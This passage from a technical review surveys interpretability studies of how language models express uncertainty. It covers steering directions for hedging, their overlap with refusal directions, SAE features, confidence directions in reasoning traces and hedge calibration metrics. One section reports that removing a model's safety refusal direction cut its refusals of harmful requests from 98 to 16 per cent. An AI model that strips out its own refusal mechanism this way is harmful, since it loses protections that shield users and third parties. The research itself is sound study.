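The researchers' correction method, Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration, sets the strength of the push separately for each question. It first uses the classifier to flag likely hallucinations. For a flagged answer, the strength is the gap between semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{SE(x)}{\ln N} - VU(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

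$N$ is the number of samples, and $\ln N$ is the highest entropy they can have, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above $\alpha_{\max}$ with $\alpha_{\max}$.

In the invented example from earlier, six of a model's ten answers named Bournemouth and the entropy was 0.90. Dividing by the maximum, $\ln 10 = 2.30$, gives a first term of 0.39. If the judge finds little doubt in the answers and scores them at 0.10 on average, then $\alpha = 0.39 - 0.10 = 0.29$. In Llama, the program adds 0.29 times the direction at each of 17 layers. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so if the 17 directions were parallel, their sum would have a length of about 4.9 by the last layer. The answer might change from "Bournemouth" to "I'm not certain, but it may be Bournemouth".

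If the model had already hedged and scored 0.50, the gap would be negative and $\alpha$ would be zero. The method can only add hedging, so a model that says "maybe Bournemouth" in all ten samples would keep its unnecessary "maybe".

Closing the gap also doesn't quite produce faithful expression. If ten samples split evenly between two cities, the model's confidence in either one is 0.5, so a faithful answer would express 0.5 doubt. The formula instead gives a target of $\ln 2 / \ln 10 = 0.30$. With 100 samples and the same even split, the target would be 0.15.

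Ji and colleagues set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4 for Mistral, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap can't be larger than 1, so limits of 3 and 4 would have no effect in the formula as published. They probably also multiplied the gap by some factor in their experiments.

The next table gives the results as percentages of questions, averaged over the three collections. A confident hallucination is a wrong answer with expressed uncertainty below a threshold. Before steering, the models rarely gave a hedged wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so the researchers counted all hallucinations at that stage as confident.

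| Model | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30 per cent on average, with a small loss of correct answers. Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to express shades of doubt instead of declining to answer, but it mainly made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral decline, and these were the two models where it reduced confident hallucinations most in relative terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points. Answers that were still wrong but now hedged made up 3.4 points of that drop, and the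 other 6.7 points were no longer wrong answers. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, which matches those 6.7 points plus the 2.1 points of lost correct answers. Refusals also account for about two thirds of Mistral's improvement. In Qwen and the larger Llama, more than half of the improvement came from hedging.

The wording followed semantic entropy more closely afterwards. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 in Qwen.

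To check that the direction itself matters, the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B along random vectors, with the same strength and on the same questions. The figures are again percentages of confident hallucinations:

| | No steering | Random vectors | Uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced hallucinations three quarters as much as the uncertainty direction did, and on the other two collections between a third and two fifths as much. Perhaps any disturbance can change a model's response when its uncertainty is high. The effect on wording is much more specific to the uncertainty direction. On NQ-Open, that direction raised the expressed uncertainty of wrong answers from 0.37 to 0.54, while random vectors raised it only to 0.38. The change in wording is therefore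 better evidence for the direction than the drop in hallucinations.

Measuring semantic entropy requires sampling ten answers per question. Linear probes can avoid this sampling by predicting both kinds of uncertainty from the question's activations. With these predictions, Llama's rate of confident hallucinations fell to an average of 26.8 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent with sampling. On TriviaQA, the predictions reduced the rate by only one percentage point.

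An example from the appendix shows what stronger steering does and how the method can go wrong. The question asks which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. Without steering, the model correctly answered the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it said it was uncertain but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

The other question is which horse won the 2013 Grand National. The sampled answers in the appendix all correctly name Auroras Encore but differ on the jockey and the finishing time. The clustering treated these as differences in meaning, which put the entropy at 1.83, or 79 per cent of the maximum. After steering, the model generated a disclaimer about having no access to real-time data and did not name a horse. A measure of uncertainty about the horse alone would have left the original answer unchanged.

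### Is it a single direction for hedging?

Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction mediates expressed uncertainty. Their experiments show that moving the activations along one direction per layer is enough to change how much uncertainty a model expresses. It is less clear whether that direction represents hedging and whether it is the only one.

The method would have returned one direction per layer no matter how many the model uses. The contrast groups were also extreme. For the correction method, the doubtful group contained questions with a score of at least 0.9, and the confident group contained questions with a score of at most 0.05. An answer as hedged as "I'm not really sure, but it may be episode 2" scores only 0.4, so the doubtful group must consist mostly of questions the model declined to answer. The direction is therefore probably closer to the difference between "I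 don't know" and a plain answer than to the difference between "perhaps" and "certainly". The Manhattan example suggests that the two differences partly overlap, since a moderate push produced a hedge and a strong one produced a refusal. To measure the overlap, a researcher would need a second direction, computed from hedged responses that still give an answer.

Another concern is that a language model both selected the two groups and scored the steered answers, so both steps could have tracked some property of the text other than hedging. In the appendices, the researchers found that directions based on scores from two other judges, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 72B, were very similar to the original in the middle and later layers. They also scored answers without a judge, using an embedding model (a network that turns a text's meaning into a vector) to measure how similar each answer was to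 a list of typical phrases. Steering Llama with the resulting direction again made its answers more doubtful.

These checks make it unlikely that the direction is an artefact of one judge. But they don't separate hedging from declining, because the list of phrases includes both "This is just an educated guess, but..." and "No idea, sorry." A second list, which also covers doubts that nobody can resolve, such as "Nobody knows", led to a similar direction, so the direction doesn't seem to distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from a question without a known answer.

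The researchers read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so the direction can't simply detect hedges in the answer, as an SAE feature for "probably" might. However, it may partly reflect how obscure the questions are. All three collections include obscure names, so the similarity of the three directions doesn't rule this out. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found this kind of contamination in Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference in means between questions the model declined and questions it answered wrongly also reflected their topic and how current it was.

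Better-matched examples reduce the problem. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, directions from these pairs had a larger effect on how often the model declined to answer than directions from unmatched questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns confidence stated as numbers, matches examples more closely by using each question with 11 prompts that call for different levels of confidence. This cancels out the topic, but the direction may instead capture something about the instructions.

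Successful steering also doesn't prove that a model normally uses the direction, as Che and Li's experiments with the unknown-entity feature showed. Ji and colleagues added and subtracted their direction but didn't report copying its natural value from one question into another.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different reasons not to comply, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Pushing along any of them still made the model refuse more often, with about the same increase in refusals of harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for the missing context.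 If many different directions can produce a behaviour, finding one that works is weak evidence of how many the model uses.

When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. Adding a direction had not revealed these differences between types of refusal. No one appears to have run the corresponding test for hedging by removing the uncertainty direction and checking whether any hedges remain.

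### Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

If the uncertainty direction mostly represents declining to answer, it might overlap with the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi and others had found that refusal direction earlier. Ji and colleagues modeled their work on it but didn't report how similar the two directions are. Three later studies compared refusing harmful requests with declining for lack of knowledge, and their results conflict.

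Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a large overlap in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Itai and colleagues found a small one, and Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found hardly any.

| Study | Model | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and retrained versions | 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement |
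| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 between the most effective layers |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

The difference between models can't explain much of this, since Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are close relatives. The choice of questions is a more likely reason. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a template. One prompt in each set is about something that doesn't exist, another is a harmful or intrusive request, and the other two are acceptable versions of these. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" keeps the topic constant, but it also makes the unanswerable prompt sound intrusive. A model may then decline it partly for safety reasons, which would make the two directions more similar. Itai and colleagues based their unanswerable questions on ordinary factual ones, so they raise few safety concerns.

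The behavioural results also conflict. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 16 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions that Llama declined didn't change significantly (82 to 88 per cent). Itai and colleagues did find an effect on answers about missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. They asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. Without steering, the model didn't recall the character, but with the safety direction subtracted, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Even a cosine of 0.19 is well above the value of about 0.02 expected for random directions in 2,560 dimensions, so strong steering could plausibly have this side effect.

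The overlap between the two directions also varies with depth. Son and colleagues found that the parts specific to each kind of refusal became distinct only in the last few layers. The shared direction there raises the logits of "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The drop in "certainly" more likely reflects the use of "Certainly!" to open a helpful reply than growing doubt.

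Itai and colleagues also computed a direction for ambiguous questions, such as one about the release date of a film that shares its title with other films. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the missing-knowledge direction, so the two are largely separate. Steering the model along the ambiguity direction made it ask which bill a question about the Pledge of Allegiance referred to, instead of giving a confident wrong answer as it had before. An answer can therefore sound doubtful for at least two reasons, missing knowledge and ambiguity, and the direction that Ji and colleagues found may be an average over both.

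### SAE features behind doubtful answers

No published study appears to have broken this direction down into SAE features, but Kazei did so for a related direction. Kazei trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tell questions the model was about to decline from questions it was about to get wrong. Nearly all of the model's refusals begin with a hedge about time, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The SAE features most active before refusals included one for this kind of hedge, several for formal and polite language, one for apologies and one for the opening word "As".

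Only the feature for "As" had a clear effect on the output. Pushing along it made the opening word of a refusal the most likely next word for all 30 wrongly answered questions tested. The apology feature was active before 97 per cent of refusals, but pushing along it never produced an apology. Most of these features therefore seem to accompany a cautious style without determining the words the model uses.

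Changing the first word also did not reliably make the model decline. After a strong push along the probe's direction, 97 to 100 per cent of the answers began like refusals, but only 30 per cent became refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Kazei got the same rate of about one in three by forcing the opening word without changing any activations. Directions from the probe, the SAE and direct optimisation all had this effect, although they were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

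The direction in Ji and colleagues' work may still affect more than the first word. They pushed at every token in up to 17 layers, whereas Kazei pushed once, at the last token of the prompt. The SAE also reconstructed only half of the variance in the activations, so it may have missed other relevant features.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested features for expressed uncertainty on new material, Lepori and colleagues' descriptions of probable and improbable events. It set the 20 strongest features in Qwen3-4B to between one and five times their usual activity while the model responded to the descriptions, and Claude Haiku rated how certain the responses sounded. For probable events, some responses moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", but raising the activity further had no additional effect, and the "very certain" responses stayed that way. For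 improbable events, the responses kept becoming more doubtful as the activity increased.

The study presents this as confirmation of the linear dimension that Ji and colleagues found. The result shows that the features affect wording outside the data used to find them, but it can't show that expressed uncertainty has only one dimension, because the intervention changed 20 features together. The same intervention added much less doubt when the event was an ordinary one, which suggests that the wording also depends on how the model processes the event, and that this limits how far the intervention can change the answer.

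## Hedging and confidence in step-by-step reasoning

Most of the answers in these experiments were a sentence or two long, so a hedge had little later text to affect. Reasoning models offer a better test of whether hedges matter because they work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens, and phrases such as "maybe", "wait" and "I think the answer is 107" may appear in it many times. After each proposed answer, the model either commits to it or backtracks, meaning it checks its work or tries something else. A researcher can therefore change a hedge, or the activations at that point, and see what the model does next.

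### Answer proposals and backtracking

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and R1-Distill (a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). The models attempted each problem four times. The problems came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

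To find the answer proposals in a mathematics trace, the researchers had another language model list every answer proposed in the trace. A program then tagged each sentence containing one of those answers, and the language model picked out the tagged sentences that settled on an answer. On 30 traces the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 per cent of its picks were right, and it found 79 per cent of the proposals. For multiple-choice questions, where the program tagged answer letters instead, 87 per cent of its picks were right, and it found 91 per cent of the proposals.

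The language model was instructed to skip sentences like "maybe the answer is 5" unless they also presented the answer as settled, so most openly hedged guesses are missing from the data. The traces can't show how often a model abandons an answer after writing "maybe", and the evidence on hedges comes from experiments that changed the text or the activations.

Between 84 and 89 per cent of the runs, depending on the model, contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per run. Most backtracking therefore ended with the model returning to the answer it already had. This suggests that the models could often have stopped earlier, although checking an answer can be useful even when it finds no error.

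Cheng and colleagues counted seven words as signs of backtracking: "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Another". One of these words immediately followed 52 to 62 per cent of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but only 1 to 2 per cent of the final ones. A model's backtracking probability is the total probability it gives to these words as the next token.

### A confidence direction that changes backtracking

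To measure stated confidence, the researchers cut the trace off after a proposal and added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The confidence direction is the difference between the mean activations for proposals with high and low ratings, taken at the end of the added text. They also computed a commitment direction by subtracting activations for earlier proposals from those for final ones, taken at the end of the proposal itself.

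They then steered each model at the last token of 500 other proposals, half of them final. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer. Each cell in the table gives the effect of a negative push, then a positive one, using the version of the direction that worked best for that measure.

| Model and direction | Change in backtracking probability | Change in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
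|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | +0.36, −0.22 | −3.5, +1.2 |
| Olmo 3, commitment | +0.26, −0.30 | −0.5, +0.6 |
| Qwen 3, confidence | +0.42, −0.22 | −3.3, +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, commitment | +0.40, −0.24 | −0.6, +0.6 |
| R1-Distill, confidence | +0.40, −0.34 | −5.2, +0.9 |
| R1-Distill, commitment | +0.43, −0.38 | −0.3, +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction, although the researchers had built it from ratings and at a different token. The commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. Among the third of proposals with the lowest ratings, it added 0.4 to 1.2 points, while the confidence direction added 1.9 to 2.5. Across all proposals, the commitment direction's positive effect looks like half that of the confidence direction in Olmo and Qwen, but many of those ratings were already close to 9 and had little room to rise.

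This one-way transfer would make sense if low confidence were one cause of backtracking. Lowering the model's confidence would then make it backtrack more, but pushing it towards "However" would not make it less sure of its answer. The tokens that each direction promotes fit this account. In Olmo, the negative end of the commitment direction promotes "However" and "But", and the positive end promotes the start of the tag that closes the reasoning. The negative end of the confidence direction promotes "questionable", "vaguely", "uncertain" and "unclear", while the positive end promotes "flawless" and "perfected". In R1-Distill, the negative end of the confidence direction promotes Chinese phrases for "not necessarily" and "not sure". Neither "maybe" nor "perhaps" is in the top ten for any of the models, so the confidence direction doesn't appear to work mainly by promoting those two hedges.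 The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03 around the layers where confidence steering works best.

Cheng and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the confidence direction's effect on backtracking. The first was that the added sentence might just have brought out the model's intention to backtrack, so they built a direction from proposals with high and low backtracking probability. This direction changed backtracking more than the confidence direction did, but stated confidence differed by only 0.4 to 1.1 points between its negative and positive pushes, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. The second was that the confidence direction tracked position, because models tend to rate later proposals higher. When the researchers rebuilt it from high- and low-confidence groups matched for position in the trace, it kept 89 per cent of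 its effect on backtracking. However, they didn't test a random direction, and a push as long as the residual stream vector itself could disturb a model in many ways.

In runs without steering, the projection of a proposal's activations onto the confidence direction correlated with whether the proposal was final in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64). Stated confidence correlated less strongly (0.33 and 0.26). In runs that ended in a wrong answer, stated confidence had almost no correlation with stopping, while the projection still correlated with it (0.36 in Olmo and 0.58 in Qwen). The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will stop that is missing from its stated confidence. In R1-Distill, the projection did not correlate with stopping, but it did correlate with backtracking probability.

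A model can stop reasoning for reasons other than confidence. Cheng and colleagues noticed that some traces end in resignation, with the model commenting on how long it has spent and going with the answer it has.

### Written hedges compared with steering

When a model writes "perhaps the answer is 12" and then backtracks, the word "perhaps" may have caused the backtracking, or low confidence may have caused both, with the word itself having no effect. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers changed the sentence and kept the rest of the trace.

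They took final proposals after which the model was about to end its reasoning, and either replaced each proposal with a hedged one or added a hedged one after it. They averaged the results over three hedged sentences. One opened by admitting a lack of confidence, one said the answer "may be" X (the value in the original proposal), and one began with "Perhaps".

For comparison, they left the text unchanged and steered the last token of the proposal towards low confidence at half strength. The table gives the change in backtracking probability, followed by the change in the share of runs that ended their reasoning within 256 tokens, both in percentage points.

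| Model | Hedge replaces the proposal | Hedge follows the proposal | Steering at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +30.3, −18.4 | +36.4, −19.0 | +22.8, −12.6 |
| Qwen 3 | +31.6, −15.8 | +11.9, −4.6 | +30.9, −17.1 |
| R1-Distill | +32.5, −16.7 | +16.0, −3.7 | +29.5, −13.4 |

The backtracking probability in unaltered traces was about 5 per cent in Olmo and Qwen and 14 per cent in R1-Distill. Replacing one sentence with a hedge raised it to between 35 and 46 per cent. Part of this increase comes from inserting any foreign sentence into the trace. In Qwen, the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" raised the probability by 9.5 points, which leaves about 22 points attributable to the hedge.

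A written hedge can therefore influence a model's reasoning as well as reflect its state, because it can make the model reconsider a question it was about to settle. But Olmo still finished within 256 tokens in nearly 80 per cent of runs after a hedged replacement, down from 97 per cent, and some of the other runs may only have needed a little longer. The researchers also chose the hedges and put them where the model had been ready to stop. A hedge that the model writes itself usually comes with other signs of doubt, so its own effect could be smaller or larger.

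The experiment doesn't show how the hedge works. Reading "perhaps" may move the model's activations along the same confidence direction that the researchers used for steering. Measuring the activations' projection onto that direction before and after the replacement would test this.

The reverse experiment used mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. The researchers inserted either a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or the neutral one. Without an inserted sentence, only 3 to 11 per cent of these runs would have ended their reasoning within 128 tokens. The cells again give the change in backtracking probability, then the change in the share of runs that stopped.

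| Model | Neutral sentence added | Confident sentence added | Steering at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +6.3, +6.2 | −2.7, +15.9 | −47.9, +10.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −3.4, +18.2 | −13.9, +27.3 | −70.3, +15.6 |
| R1-Distill | −10.8, +23.8 | −31.0, +44.2 | −70.8, +26.2 |

Steering was far better at preventing a backtracking word, but the added confident sentence stopped more runs. The next word is an imperfect guide to what the model does afterwards, because after a single steered token the model can continue without "Wait" or "But" and still keep reasoning. Much of the confident sentence's effect also comes from repetition, since the neutral sentence had between 39 and 67 per cent of the same effect. Models tend to state their answer twice when they are about to finish, so a second statement may be a cue to stop. "My final answer" also signals the end, which is not quite the same as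 expressing confidence.

Replacing the proposal with a confident sentence changed the probability of backtracking by about one point in Olmo and Qwen and by 6 in R1-Distill, much less than the 30 points or more from a hedged replacement at the end of a trace. Perhaps a hedge gives a model a reason to recheck its reasoning, while a confident sentence doesn't remove the reasons for doubt in the preceding text.

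The results support the conclusion that both the wording and the activations can change whether a model goes on reasoning. They don't fully support Cheng and colleagues' broader conclusion that steering is more reliable than changing the words. Steering at full strength beat both kinds of hedged sentence in all three models, but at half strength it was about as effective as a hedged replacement, or slightly less so. Since a sentence and a vector have no common unit of strength, neither setting is clearly the right one to compare.

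### Trace length and the wording of proposals

In the next experiment, the researchers steered along the confidence direction at every token after a proposal, at strengths from a tenth to three quarters of the full push. The best strength differed between models. For proposals in the middle of a trace, the best positive setting shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about 4.2 further proposals. The best negative setting added 2,511 tokens and about 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but stronger steering could be destructive. At half strength in the negative direction, Qwen generated an average of 14,380 more tokens and its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points.

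Doubt helped Olmo somewhat in recovering from mistakes. On problems that it had solved in at least one run, Olmo recovered from 16 per cent of wrong proposals without steering, 11 per cent when steered towards confidence and 18 per cent when steered towards doubt. Steering towards confidence also made Olmo less likely to abandon a correct answer (4 per cent of cases instead of 7), which helps to explain why overall accuracy barely changed.

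In ordinary use, a program has to steer a model without information about where the proposals will come. Steering weakly towards confidence from the first token made responses 8 to 20 per cent shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Starting the steering after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but eliminated about half or more of the reduction in length.

To see whether the direction also affects wording, the researchers had the models rewrite proposals while steering at half strength. On one competition problem, Olmo originally proposed 107 because it couldn't find anything better, then added that "maybe the answer is smaller". When steered towards confidence, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and would go with it. Steering changed how the model justified its answer and what it did next, but didn't remove every hedge, since "I think" appears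 in both versions.

Steering towards doubt had the opposite effect. Without steering, R1-Distill wrote that it was confident a lunch cost $155, which was correct. With steering, it gave the same amount, wrote that it wanted to make sure it hadn't missed anything, and started checking again. Qwen abandoned a proposal and wrote "But let's think about another possibility". These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't count hedges across all the rewritten proposals. The examples suggest that one direction can influence a stated number, the wording of a proposal and the decision to continue. Ji and colleagues derived their direction for short answers from the wording itself, and nobody appears to have compared the two directions.

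### SAE features selected by "perhaps" and "wait"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for SAE features behind reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words that were much more common in the traces. After dropping words that are frequent in books generally, they chose ten by hand. Their examples include "wait", "but", "however", "alternatively" and the hedges "perhaps" and "maybe", but not "likely" or "probably".

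Their measure, ReasonScore, favours features that are active around these words. For feature $i$, let $\mu_i^{near}$ be its average activation from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{far}$ its average everywhere else:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{near}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{near}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{far}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{far}}$$

$H_i$ is an entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, that measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. A feature active around only one word has $H_i = 0$ and can't get a positive score. If its activity is split equally between two words, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the first term falls to 43 per cent of its value. ReasonScore therefore selects features for the general style of a trace rather than features for a single hedge, like the "likely" features on Neuronpedia.

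Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read examples of each, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with ten of these and found that seven consistently improved performance. The largest gain came from a feature they had labelled as uncertainty, which raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, or four more problems out of 30. They had chosen nine of the ten features partly for their gains on MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks, so the improvements on that benchmark are probably somewhat inflated.

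They associate these features with longer reasoning, and one of them lengthened traces by 14 to 21 per cent. But amplifying the uncertainty feature shortened traces by 3 to 8 per cent on all three benchmarks. If the feature only made the model doubt its answers, we would expect more checking and longer traces, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. It may have improved the answers in some other way.

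Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the original Llama model, before its reasoning training. They found none in an SAE trained on ordinary text, and only 4 per cent after further training that SAE on reasoning traces. By contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives a steering direction for backtracking from a base model's activations at tokens before the backtracking begins. Both results can hold, because a base model may represent something that reasoning training later uses, even if an SAE has no closely matching feature for it.

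### Do the features respond to reasoning or to words?

ReasonScore selects features by their activity around certain words, so it can't show that they represent anything beyond those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in six models, including the Llama model from Galichin and colleagues' study, with the same SAE. In each setting, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into the ordinary text.

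Across the settings, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active. For Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the figure was 77 per cent for features selected on mathematics traces and 59 per cent for those selected on more general traces. These percentages include small effects, and they are higher because each feature was classified by the insertion method that affected it most.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, wrote ordinary text containing that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning traces to remove it. The ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning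 feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out".

A calculation in the same paper suggests why SAEs might favour words. Suppose that reasoning activations consist of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", with strength $a$, and a varying part of typical size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the code keeps $a - \lambda/2$ of the cue. The share of the varying part's squared length that it keeps is at most

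$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the code keeps 90 per cent of the cue's strength. It keeps at most 48 per cent of the varying part if $n$ is 100, and at most 0.3 per cent if $n$ is 900. When $n$ is 900, each varying component is so small that the penalty removes it. The calculation assumes that reasoning is spread out in this way, which nobody has established.

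These results weaken the case for the ReasonScore features but don't settle it, because Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different measure and may not have tested the same 46. Their standard also fits uncertainty poorly. A feature that tracked doubt perfectly should fire on a web page whose writer is unsure of a date, but their definition would count that against it. The more relevant test for hedging would apply their paraphrase test to doubt, by checking whether a feature stays active when a model is unsure of its answer but states it without "maybe", "perhaps" or "wait".

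## Whether the hedges models choose match their confidence

One way to judge the hedges in ordinary answers is by how people read them, as the faithfulness score described earlier does. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70 per cent, the word understates a model's confidence when 95 per cent of its other answers to the same question agree with the hedged one.

The other standard defines a hedge by how the model uses it. A model might write "perhaps" whenever nine in ten of its answers to a question agree. New users would misread the word, but someone who knew how the model used it could correct for that, provided the model was consistent. Asking the model what number "perhaps" stands for isn't enough, because it may use the word differently from how it defines it.

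### The average confidence behind each hedge

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models by the second standard, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from 11 datasets, including science exams, obscure facts and yes-or-no judgements about pairs of sentences. Liu and Cohan prompted the models to give a short answer that hedged precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence.

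For every answer, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to the same question. A judge model compared each sentence $s$ of the original with each new answer $k$ and gave a score $x_k$ of 0 if the new answer supported the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. The model's confidence in the sentence is

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k$$

The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge $E$ is the average confidence of the $S_E$ sentences that contain it:

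$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S_E}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Here is the calculation for five invented sentences:

| Sentence | Support | Neither | Contradict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge probably opened in 1932. | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| The composer was probably Danish. | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| The lake is probably 40 metres deep. | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Perhaps the film came out in 1974. | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
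| The novel is perhaps set in Lisbon. | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.45 |

The MIC of "probably" is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.70, and that of "perhaps" is (0.75 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.60. The average is higher for "probably", as expected, but the model is surer of the film's date than of the composer's nationality or the lake's depth, so a reader who knew both averages would still learn little about the model's confidence from a single hedge.

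Liu and Cohan calculated a separate MIC for each combination of model, dataset and hedge, using only hedges that appeared at least ten times. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker with its own MIC.

### How stable the values are

The researchers tested whether the values carry over to new sentences by measuring the average gap between a hedge's MIC and the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. In the example, where "probably" has an MIC of 0.70, a new "probably" sentence with a confidence of 0.95 would have a gap of 0.25. They tested new questions from the same dataset, then questions from different datasets.

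They also measured the spread of the hedges' MICs within each dataset, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, MICs of 0.70 and 0.60 give a spread of 0.08. Finally, they ranked the hedges by MIC on each dataset and scored how well the rankings agree between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedged sentences only |
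|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
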